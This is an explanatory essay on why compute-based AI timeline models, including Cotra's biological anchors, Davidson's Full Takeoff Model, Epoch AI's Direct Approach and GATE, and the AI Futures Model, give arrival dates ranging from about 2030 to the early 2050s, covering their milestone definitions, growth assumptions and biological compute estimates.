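# Why compute-based AI timeline models produce different arrival dates

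## The models and the calculation they share

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when advanced AI will arrive. It estimates how much computation training such an AI would take, projects how much developers will be able to afford, and finds the year in which they can afford enough. The best-known examples are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) and Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), both written at the foundation Open Philanthropy; the Direct Approach (2023) and GATE (2025), both from the research institute Epoch AI; and the AI Futures Model (December 2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Their central estimates of the arrival date range from about 2030 to the early 2050s.

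The idea predates these models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that announced the AI Futures Model, traces it to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared how many operations computers and the human brain perform each second. In 1988 Moravec forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional) for 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, each forecast it for the late 2020s. Cotra instead asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI, which is far more than the AI uses in one second.

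Other forecasts don't use a compute requirement. Epoch AI's review of published forecasts includes an earlier model by Davidson that estimates the chance of success in a given year only from how long researchers have tried and failed. Its median arrival date is after 2100. Anyone who accepts a date in the 2030s or 2040s from a compute-based model is therefore relying on the claim that a knowable amount of computation would be enough.

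### Compute and effective compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. An AI model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so an increase from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP is three OOMs.

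Developers also learn to do more with the same hardware. In this literature, algorithmic progress means a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's main evidence for it, quoted in the 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, was an experiment by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained a series of image-recognition models and found that the best one from 2019 needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, to reach AlexNet's performance.

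Effective compute measures hardware and algorithms on one scale by multiplying physical training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of a stated year. In an example from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. The reference year matters and is easy to overlook. The report puts Davidson's median requirement for AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but the model's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives the same 10³⁶ for 2022 algorithms. Davidson thought that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about once a year, so the two requirements differ by a factor of roughly four.

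### The identity

All the models rest on one multiplication:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the money spent on computation for the largest single training run. FLOP per dollar is how much computation the hardware provides for each dollar. The forecast arrival date is the first year in which effective compute reaches the compute requirement, the amount the modeller considers sufficient for the AI in question.

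Davidson writes the identity in this form. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same parts under other names. It combines investment and hardware price performance into "physical FLOP", then adjusts that for algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra instead applies algorithmic progress to the requirement, which she states as FLOP with 2020 algorithms and lowers each year as algorithms improve. Dividing the requirement by algorithmic efficiency gives the same crossing date as multiplying the available compute by that efficiency.

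Since the three factors multiply, their growth in OOMs adds up. If developers double their spending while hardware becomes twice as cheap and algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises eightfold, or about 0.9 OOMs. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 11.5 OOMs short of his requirement of 10³⁶. Developers would need 23 years to reach that requirement at a steady half an OOM a year, but less than 12 at one OOM a year.

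The identity rests on a strong assumption. Davidson's framework assumes that some quantity of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had been given that compute and two to five years to experiment with it, and that every later discovery only reduces the quantity needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected this when Cotra's report appeared. He expected a paradigm change that couldn't be expressed as a reduction in the compute needed, much as no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such change had come by 2026 and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable. That is a fair point, but smooth progress so far doesn't prove that the remaining progress will be of the same kind.

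The calculation makes two further simplifications. First, it has no separate term for training data. Davidson leaves data out, and the AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that it improves in proportion to algorithms. Second, the crossing date is when someone could train the AI, which may be earlier than when anyone does. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* makes this point about Cotra's model and guesses that engineering, training and economic effect could take up to four more years.

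### Threshold-crossing models and feedback models

Let E(t) be effective compute in year t, and R the requirement. In a threshold-crossing model, E(t) depends only on the calendar year. The modeller fixes the paths of spending, hardware prices and algorithms in advance, so they would not change even if AI could already do half of all research. Growth can still slow along these paths. Cotra, for example, sets in advance a slowdown in spending growth until spending reaches a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy. The probability of arrival by year t is the probability that R is no larger than E(t). Biological anchors and the Direct Approach are both threshold-crossing models.

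In a feedback model, at least one factor grows at a rate that depends on how capable AI already is, and so on E(t) itself. More effective compute yields AI that can do more of the work, which speeds up research or raises investment, so effective compute grows faster. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model are all feedback models, but they include different effects of AI. The Full Takeoff Model includes AI's effect on software research, hardware research and the wider economy, which in turn pays for training runs. In GATE, investment, compute, automation and economic growth determine one another. The AI Futures Model includes only AI's effect on software research and leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

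If AI only speeds up progress, adding feedback to a threshold-crossing model can make its date earlier but not later. A feedback model can therefore give a later date than a threshold-crossing model only if some other input delays it.

### The headline dates

A "central date" can come from two procedures. In a best-guess run, the modeller sets each input to a single central value and runs the model once. In a Monte Carlo analysis, the modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, runs the model thousands of times with values drawn from those distributions, and reports the median result. The two procedures can give different results. Davidson estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them at about five years in the best-guess run and about three in the Monte Carlo analysis.

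Cotra's procedure lies in between. She gives the compute requirement a very wide distribution but treats hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as single values, which a critic quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* objected to.

| Model | Author and year | Milestone | Source of the requirement | Treatment of growth | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI (impact comparable to the industrial revolution) becomes affordable to train | Brains, lifetimes, genomes and evolution | Set in advance | 2052: median over the requirement, with best-guess growth inputs |
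| Direct Approach | Epoch AI, 2023 | Training of transformative AI | Scaling laws for predicting human text | Set in advance; users can change it | Varies with the user's settings; the output is a probability for each year |
| Full Takeoff Model | Tom Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Same distribution as biological anchors | Feedback through research, hardware and spending | 2043: Monte Carlo median |
| GATE | Epoch AI, 2025 | AGI, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it | Same method as biological anchors, according to the same post | Feedback, including investment | 2034: run with median inputs, also from that post |
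| AI Futures Model | AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AGI project | Extrapolation of a benchmark trend | Feedback through software research | Late 2030: median of the model's output with one author's inputs |

The benchmark in the last row comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans. The date beside it, mid-2032, is the personal forecast of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors. The announcement also gives 2032 as the new model's date when comparing it with its predecessor, so the year is cited both as the model's output and as Lifland's forecast.

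### Why one model has several dates

Writers give the biological anchors date as 2050, 2052 or 2053. Cotra herself stated a median of 2050, and in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she called the report's probabilities roughly close to her all-things-considered view at the time. The model's output is slightly later. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that Cotra's best-guess inputs give a probability of about 46% by 2050. Epoch AI's review gives 47% by 2050 and a median of 2052, and the essay *Biological Anchors* also takes a median of 2052 from the report.

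Davidson used 2053 when he compared Cotra's model with his own. The extra year probably comes from rounding or interpolation, since a curve that is at 46% or 47% in 2050 and rises by one or two percentage points a year reaches 50% between 2052 and 2054. The choice among these three dates makes no substantive difference. In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her personal median to 2040, but that date reflects two more years of evidence and should not be treated as the 2020 model's result.

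The reported dates for the Full Takeoff Model vary more, and part of the variation is unexplained. Davidson's report gives 2043, and *Monte Carlo analysis* supports that figure with a median AGI year of 2043.2. The mean in the same table is 2051 because a tail of very late runs pulls it up. The 2040 figure comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which attributes it to the parameter settings Davidson chose. It most likely came from a single best-guess run, since that would fit the wording and the Monte Carlo median is 2043.

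*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a Monte Carlo median of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years, while the results page gives a median of 2043 and a takeoff of 2.9 years. The description covers only runs in which AGI arrives before 2100, but excluding the latest runs would make the median earlier. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that the results page is based on 10,000 samples, enough to limit random variation in the median to a few months. Epoch also ran a second, more aggressive analysis with different assumptions about the requirement, but that should give earlier dates. The remaining explanation is that the two pages used different versions of the inputs or the code. The confusion over 2020 and 2022 algorithms might be a trace of such a revision, but neither page confirms it. The 2043 figure is the one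 to use because it is supported by a full table of results.

### Where the dates can come apart

The models' dates differ partly because they forecast different events. The AI Futures date in the table, 2030, is for the automation of coding, and in that model several more stages follow before AI matches top experts at virtually everything. Cotra's date, 2052, is for the year in which training transformative AI becomes affordable, so the 22-year gap between the two dates is not a disagreement about one event.

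Of the possible explanations for the different dates, the compute requirement has attracted the most argument, but it cannot explain why Davidson's date is ten years earlier than Cotra's, because he used the same distribution for it. The AI Futures Project did change the requirement, basing it on benchmark trends instead of comparisons with the brain because it judged that the trends had become better evidence by 2025.

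Changing the growth rates can also change a model's date, even if its structure stays the same. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with newer data from Epoch. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, whereas Epoch's figures imply 10.7. With the newer numbers, the model gives 2030, 13 years earlier than before.

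Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, also changes the arrival date, but its effect is easy to overstate. The same essay attributes the shift from 2053 to 2043 to adding this feedback. Davidson names three causes, of which only the first is feedback in the strict sense: the speed-up from automation, a higher ceiling on spending, and the possibility of running enormous numbers of AI copies to reach full automation sooner.

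Forecasters use judgement both to set a model's parameter values and to adjust its output. Lifland added about a year and a half to his model's output, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data. Judgement is harder to see in the parameter values, and the AI Futures Model's developers say that only some of its values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

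## What each model counts as the arrival of advanced AI

Forecasters can define advanced AI by what a system can do or by how it affects the world. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* favours defining it by its effects. It points out that "human-level" might mean better than every human, the top tenth or only the median, and that a set of narrow programs could change the world drastically before any single general system exists. A crossing date only estimates when a system could be trained, so modellers who want to forecast effects have to add assumptions about what happens after training.

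### The definitions

Cotra defines transformative AI as software with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. World economic growth sped up about tenfold during that period, so the software would have to raise growth from the present 2–3% a year to 20–30%, assuming that people used it wherever it was profitable. Her date does not depend on whether anyone has deployed it by then. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls Cotra's forecast an AGI forecast in its main text and mentions only in a footnote that the milestone was transformative AI.

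The Direct Approach has nearly the same milestone. Epoch AI describes it as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed, and has in mind tasks such as scientific research. To estimate the compute required, Epoch substitutes an AI whose writing, at the length of a scientific paper, a human judge cannot reliably distinguish from an expert's. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) justify this by assuming that an AI whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. They add that an AI can be as competent as an expert without being indistinguishable from one, since a program can play excellent Go in a style unlike any human's.

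An AI could therefore be transformative before it passes the test, so *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed rather than of when models will be transformative. Epoch lowers its estimate of the compute needed to allow for this. With the default inputs, the model's median date is 2029. Epoch's introduction calls this the date on which transformative AI "will be deployed", but the calculation has no deployment step.

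Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines its milestones by the tasks AI can perform. AGI is AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes working out what is wrong and deciding how to move from second to second, but not the purely physical labour. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and reorganisation needed to use it for that task, and could finish this work within a year if they made it a priority. Several narrow systems count as AGI if they cover all the tasks between them.

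Davidson measures weaker AI by the share of cognitive tasks it can do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He starts measuring the speed of AI takeoff when AI can do 20% of these tasks, a threshold he calls fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as automated driving, while at 50% it might already be close to transforming the economy. He estimates that AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

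The milestone in *GATE* (2025) is full automation, when AI can perform "essentially all tasks in the economy". Let T be the effective compute needed to train such AI, and C the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for what AI can gain from extra computation while it runs. Let Δ be the number of OOMs below T at which automation starts to rise above its present share, f₀. From that point until C reaches T, the share of tasks that AI can automate is

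f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

so each further OOM of compute automates the same additional share of tasks. The formula makes no distinction between cognitive and manual tasks. Read literally, full automation in GATE includes the physical labour that Davidson leaves out, although a requirement for training compute says little about whether anyone has built the robots. GATE's 2034 date for AGI presumably refers to full automation. Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts and not its own predictions, and that its numbers are less reliable than the general patterns it produces.

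The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI because people define it differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* instead gives a series of milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace an AGI project's entire coding staff: using at most 5% of a present-day project's compute, it would be as productive on its own as the human coders are without AI.
- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher at choosing research directions and experiments, so it can automate AI research completely.
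- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.
- Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

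The developers designed the model around AI research, and they describe its translation into general abilities as very rough.

In the announcement's comparison with the earlier model, the 2032 date is for the superhuman coder, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder is as productive as an AGI project in which every coder is as good as the best one, works 30 times faster and exists in 30 copies. With median inputs, the new model reaches this milestone in December 2031, about a year after its median date for the Automated Coder. Lifland's personal forecast of mid-2032 is for the Automated Coder, so its agreement with the announcement's 2032 date is a coincidence.

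### Training, running, deployment and growth

Developers may be able to train a system before they have enough compute to run it in place of every worker it could replace. Organisations then have to deploy it, and economic growth may speed up only after that. All the milestones require that developers can train the system, but they differ on the later steps.

| Milestone | Compute for running it | Deployment | World growth |
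|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | Not tested | Hypothetical: wherever profitable | 20–30% a year if deployed |
| Transformative AI (Direct Approach) | Not tested | Hypothetical: wide use | Large, but without a number |
| AGI (Davidson) | Enough for one copy | Must be possible within a year | Not required |
| 100% automation (Davidson) | Enough to replace every human doing the tasks | Must be possible within a year | Not required |
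| Full automation (GATE) | Calculated separately | Immediate wherever it pays | Calculated by the model |
| Automated Coder | At most 5% of the project's compute | Not required | Not required |
| TED-AI | Half of US AI compute must be enough for any 10% of the remote jobs | Not required | Not required |

Davidson distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. AI can perform a task if a single copy can do it. It can automate the task only if there is also enough compute to run the copies needed to replace every human who does it. The distinction matters because the feedback in Davidson's model depends on how much work AI does in total, and a single AGI would add only one worker to the world economy.

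In practice, the distinction moves Davidson's dates by less than a year. According to the Open Philanthropy report, under his best-guess requirements there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time developers could train the first. This surplus can bring full automation forward, because a weaker model that thinks for longer or makes many attempts can match a stronger one. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. But if training AGI took less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, there might be too little compute to run enough AGIs to speed up research much.

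None of these milestones marks when AI is actually deployed. Davidson's "readily" limits how long adoption would have to take, but actual adoption could take longer. He estimates that the share of tasks AI could automate will rise from 20% to 100% in about three years. He expects its actual use to take about ten years to rise from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, if AI is aligned with human intentions. *GATE* has no such delay. In its model, an imaginary planner allocates the whole economy's resources to maximise the value of consumption over time, and uses AI for a task as soon as the benefits exceed the costs.

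Growth is the easiest of these to measure. Davidson considered defining takeoff as the time in which world growth rises from 5% to 30% a year, but chose task shares because bottlenecks could hold back output even while AI's abilities grew explosively. In his model, however, growth rises before AI can automate every cognitive task. The median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years (about 9% growth a year) five years before that point and 2.4 years (about 33% a year) two years before it. Growth therefore passes Cotra's range of 20–30% some two or three years before full automation becomes possible. The Open Philanthropy report cautions that these growth rates are too high because the model leaves out delays in deployment. With longer delays, the same growth could come after full automation became possible, reversing the order of the two milestones.

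### The gaps inside one model

Comparing dates from different models mixes the effect of the milestone with that of every other assumption. A single set of runs isolates it. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis of the Full Takeoff Model recorded several milestones in each run, with these medians:

| Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|
| AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in software and hardware research | 2036.7 |
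| AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy | 2038.3 |
| AI can readily automate 100% of tasks in software and hardware research | 2042.9 |
| AGI | 2043.2 |
| AI can readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks in the general economy | 2043.3 |

The earliest and latest of these dates are 6.6 years apart, even though they come from the same model and inputs. AGI and full automation are about a month apart, which supports Davidson's view that compute for running AI is rarely the bottleneck. The rest of the distribution also fits his view. At the 10th percentile, where training AGI usually takes little compute, full automation comes half a year after AGI. At the 80th percentile, it comes slightly before AGI, as we would expect if surplus compute can make up for weaker models.

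Subtracting one median date from another can misstate how long the transition between milestones takes. The median dates for 20% and 100% automation of the general economy are five years apart, but the median time between these milestones is 2.9 years. In a tenth of the runs, the transition takes 12.5 years or more. These slow runs raise the average gap to 5.1 years and push the median dates apart, but have little effect on the median gap. The published durations also cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100. For research tasks, the corresponding median dates are 6.2 years apart and the median gap is 4.3 years. For world growth, the results give only a duration, a median of 2.4 years for growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

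The gaps between milestones shrink if AGI takes less compute to train. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median time from 20% to 100% automation of the general economy fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. So the choice of milestone affects the arrival date less for someone who expects a low requirement.

The AI Futures Model also produces substantial gaps between milestones. With Lifland's inputs, superintelligence has a 26% chance of following the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance of following it within three. The gap between the Automated Coder and full automation of AI research may be much shorter. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's authors, gives adjusted medians of 2030 for the Automated Coder and 2031 for the superhuman AI researcher.

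### An AI that automates research but not office work

Developers could train an AI that can do everything an AI company's researchers do but cannot do most other office work, because AI research has plenty of code to train on, requires little physical work and is done by people who are keen to automate it. In the forum discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one commenter objected that automating the entire economy is not the same as automating machine learning research, and thought superintelligence could plausibly come before the economy is fully automated.

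This AI would count as an Automated Coder and a superhuman AI researcher, but not as a TED-AI, AGI in Davidson's sense, or full automation in GATE. It would probably fall far short even of Davidson's 20% milestone for the general economy, since he estimates that only tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI. It would meet his milestone for full automation of research only if it could also do hardware research.

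It is unclear whether a system that does only AI research would meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI. It would be unlikely to raise world growth to 20% a year by itself, but it might soon develop a successor that could, so it qualifies only if the successor's effects count as its own. In 2022 Cotra adopted a somewhat lower bar. The system might pass the Direct Approach's test by writing machine learning papers that experts could not tell from human ones, or it might do excellent research in a recognisably inhuman way and fail.

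The models also differ in how much room they leave for an AI that can do only research. In the Full Takeoff Model, the median dates for full automation of research and of all cognitive work are only 0.4 years apart, so the period between them would typically be brief. GATE can hardly represent such an AI. *GATE* explicitly leaves out the automation of research, although *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it as modelling the automation of AI research. Hardware and software in GATE improve with the money invested in research, and AI contributes indirectly by raising output. An AI that could do only research would therefore appear in GATE as a small increase in the share of automated tasks, and the model would omit its direct effect on research, which is the main reason to care about it.

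### Putting the milestones on one scale

Effective compute is the common scale because every model uses it. Davidson used it to convert Cotra's milestone, transformative AI, into his own, AGI. According to the Open Philanthropy report, he assumed that AGI needs one order of magnitude more effective compute than transformative AI and raised her distribution by that amount. He also lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that training would need more compute than evolution used, and the two models' distributions match only after these adjustments.

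The conversion widens the gap between their dates. Davidson's date is already ten years earlier than the one he quotes for Cotra, even though his milestone is harder to reach. In his comparison of the models, three more OOMs delay Cotra's date from 2043 to 2050, and another three delay it to 2062, a delay of between two and four years per OOM. If one OOM is the right distance between transformative AI and AGI, the gap on a common milestone would be roughly 12 to 14 years.

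Other conversions are less certain. Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 4 OOMs more effective compute than AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, but he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap. Turning OOMs into years also requires a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, and the models' forecasts differ. A single scale also implies that AI reaches milestones in a fixed order, and an AI that was brilliant at research but poor at office work would not fit that order. The share of tasks that AI can perform is hard to measure, and both Davidson and GATE assume a fixed set of tasks, although new ones appear over time.

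The wording of a survey question can also distort forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Machines that reached the first milestone could do nearly everything the second requires, so most of the 69-year difference probably comes from how respondents understood the questions. Anyone who pools forecasts of different milestones may mistake such a difference for a real interval between events.

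The conversions are still accurate enough to show that differences in milestones cannot explain most of the spread in dates. The Direct Approach's 2029 and Cotra's 2052 are 23 years apart, yet both are dates by which developers could train AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Model's date is for an easier milestone than Cotra's, but adding 6.6 years, the widest gap between the Full Takeoff Model's median dates, would still leave it about 15 years earlier than hers.

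## Compute requirements estimated from brains and evolution

Cotra's date of 2052 depends on a compute requirement she estimated from biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation "trained" it and used the answer as a guide to how much transformative AI would need. The brain's training could mean one person's growth to adulthood or the whole history of animals with nervous systems. Cotra estimated the requirement under six interpretations, which she calls biological anchors, then gave each a probability and combined them. Her estimates, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, are as follows.

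| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
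| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra's report gives the short horizon 20% and the long horizon 15%, but Epoch AI's illustrated summary reverses the two figures.

### The lifetime and evolution anchors

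For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach its most productive age. The total is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. She then multiplies by a thousand, because AI learns much less efficiently than people. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also inherit some grasp of faces, language and physics that an AI would have to acquire.

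Cotra considers even the resulting 10²⁷ FLOP too low. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and companies would have spent far more than that if it could have bought them transformative AI. She therefore removed all probability below 10²³ FLOP from every anchor, reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷, and rescaled the rest. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, and its median rose to 10²⁸. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others less than 5%. Later training runs support her doubts. According to Epoch AI, Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is more than her estimate for a human brain over 32 years, yet PaLM did not transform the economy.

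The evolution anchor multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation in all animal brains at a typical moment. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at once, each performing 10⁴ FLOP a second. This gives 10²⁵ FLOP a second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a total of 10⁴⁵ and describes all animals other than nematodes as negligible. In Cotra's calculation, the brains of the people alive today perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second, about 70% as much as the nematodes. She leaves humans out because there were far fewer of them for most of the past.

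Cotra thinks engineers could do better than natural selection, which used needlessly large populations and a noisy measure of success. She doesn't lower her estimate to account for this, partly because it may be too low in other ways. For example, it leaves out the precursors of neurons, as well as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals and the environment in which the animals lived.

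### From a brain-sized model to FLOP

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra imagines a model that does about as much computation as a brain and estimates how much training it would need if it learned like existing AI models. Her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words.
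- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.
- P is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts.
- K × P^α is the number of data points. Cotra's central values are about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

The horizon length is how much processing one data point takes. Epoch AI describes it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has improved its performance. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about a second or less. A model learning to pick up unfamiliar video games might have to play one for an hour before anyone could tell how well it learns. A million hour-long attempts take 3,600 times as much computation as a million one-second predictions.

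For the medium-horizon anchor, for example, Cotra starts from the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and adds one OOM because human designs are probably less efficient than the brain, so F is 10¹⁶. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and a model running at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, from which she takes a value of about 30. Dividing F by this value gives a P of about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly less than the number of synapses in a human brain.

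The number of data points is 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 7 × 10¹⁴. The middle of the medium range is 8.8 hours, about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so the model would need some 700 billion years of experience. The training compute is

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 7 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower. The two results can differ because she multiplies whole probability distributions, not only their central values. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

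The other two neural-network anchors differ only in horizon length. The short horizon has a central value of 32 seconds and the long horizon one year, each about a factor of 1,000 from the medium horizon. Their median compute requirements should therefore be near 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Cotra reports 10³¹ and 10³⁸, while Epoch AI reports 10³² and 10³⁷, so they probably rounded the same results in opposite directions. Cotra's text also starts the long range at 8.8 hours, which is probably a misprint, because only Epoch AI's starting point of a million seconds gives the one-year median that both use.

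### How long the horizon has to be

Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She argues that to replace workers in general, or to carry out research with little human help, a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as quickly as a person. Standard training methods are far slower, and she doubts that researchers will design one that matches people. She expects them to use meta-learning instead, which means training a model until it develops its own efficient way of learning. Evolution probably gave animals this ability by selecting among them over generations that lasted months or years, so she starts by assuming a similarly long horizon for AI.

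The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. People can reward behaviour they expect to help later, as adults do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain those steps together. Skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program played well with a horizon of about two minutes, mostly because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

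When training has to include both short and long tasks, the average horizon depends on the mix. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last seconds, the average is about 3.7 days, which falls in the medium range. Cotra also tries a series of ten horizons, each ten times longer than the last, from one second to about 32 years. A share q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 but only 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Nobody knew the right value of q in 2020, so her choice of the medium horizon as the most likely was a judgement.

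### The genome anchor

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, and the neural-network anchors have hundreds of thousands of times as many parameters. For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the brain's computation and a horizon of 1 to 32 years but gives the model only 750 million parameters, so it needs far fewer data points. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might be able to search in the same way.

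Cotra doubts that they could design such an architecture within a few years. She finds it more plausible to treat the genome as a limit on how much a model has to learn from long experience, and tests this with the video-game example. Her neural-network formula implies that training a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain to learn new games as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. If mouse genome size set the amount of data, the cost would have been only $2–3 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning without reaching this level, which she counts as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

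### What the weights do

Cotra's combined distribution gives 90% of its weight to the six anchors and 10% to requirements beyond all of them. When she calculates dates, she assumes that AI with requirements in that 10% does not arrive this century. The anchors' medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's review of published forecasts gives the full range as 10²⁴ FLOP (the low end of the lifetime anchor) to 10⁵² FLOP (the high end of the evolution anchor).

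A simplified version of the mixture shows how the weights affect its median. It treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on its median in the table above, with a standard deviation of three OOMs, whereas Cotra's own curves vary in width and some are lopsided. The simplified mixture has a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP, which fits Davidson's median of 10³⁶ because his includes an OOM he added for AGI. A tenth of its probability lies below about 10²⁹ FLOP and a fifth above about 10⁴⁰.

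| Weights | Approximate median (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 10³⁵ |
| 15 percentage points moved from medium to short horizon | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| All neural-network weight on the short horizon | 10³² |
| All neural-network weight on the long horizon | 10³⁸ |
| 90% on the medium horizon, 10% on none of these | 8 × 10³⁴ |
| 25% on none of these, the anchors scaled down to fit | 3 × 10³⁶ |

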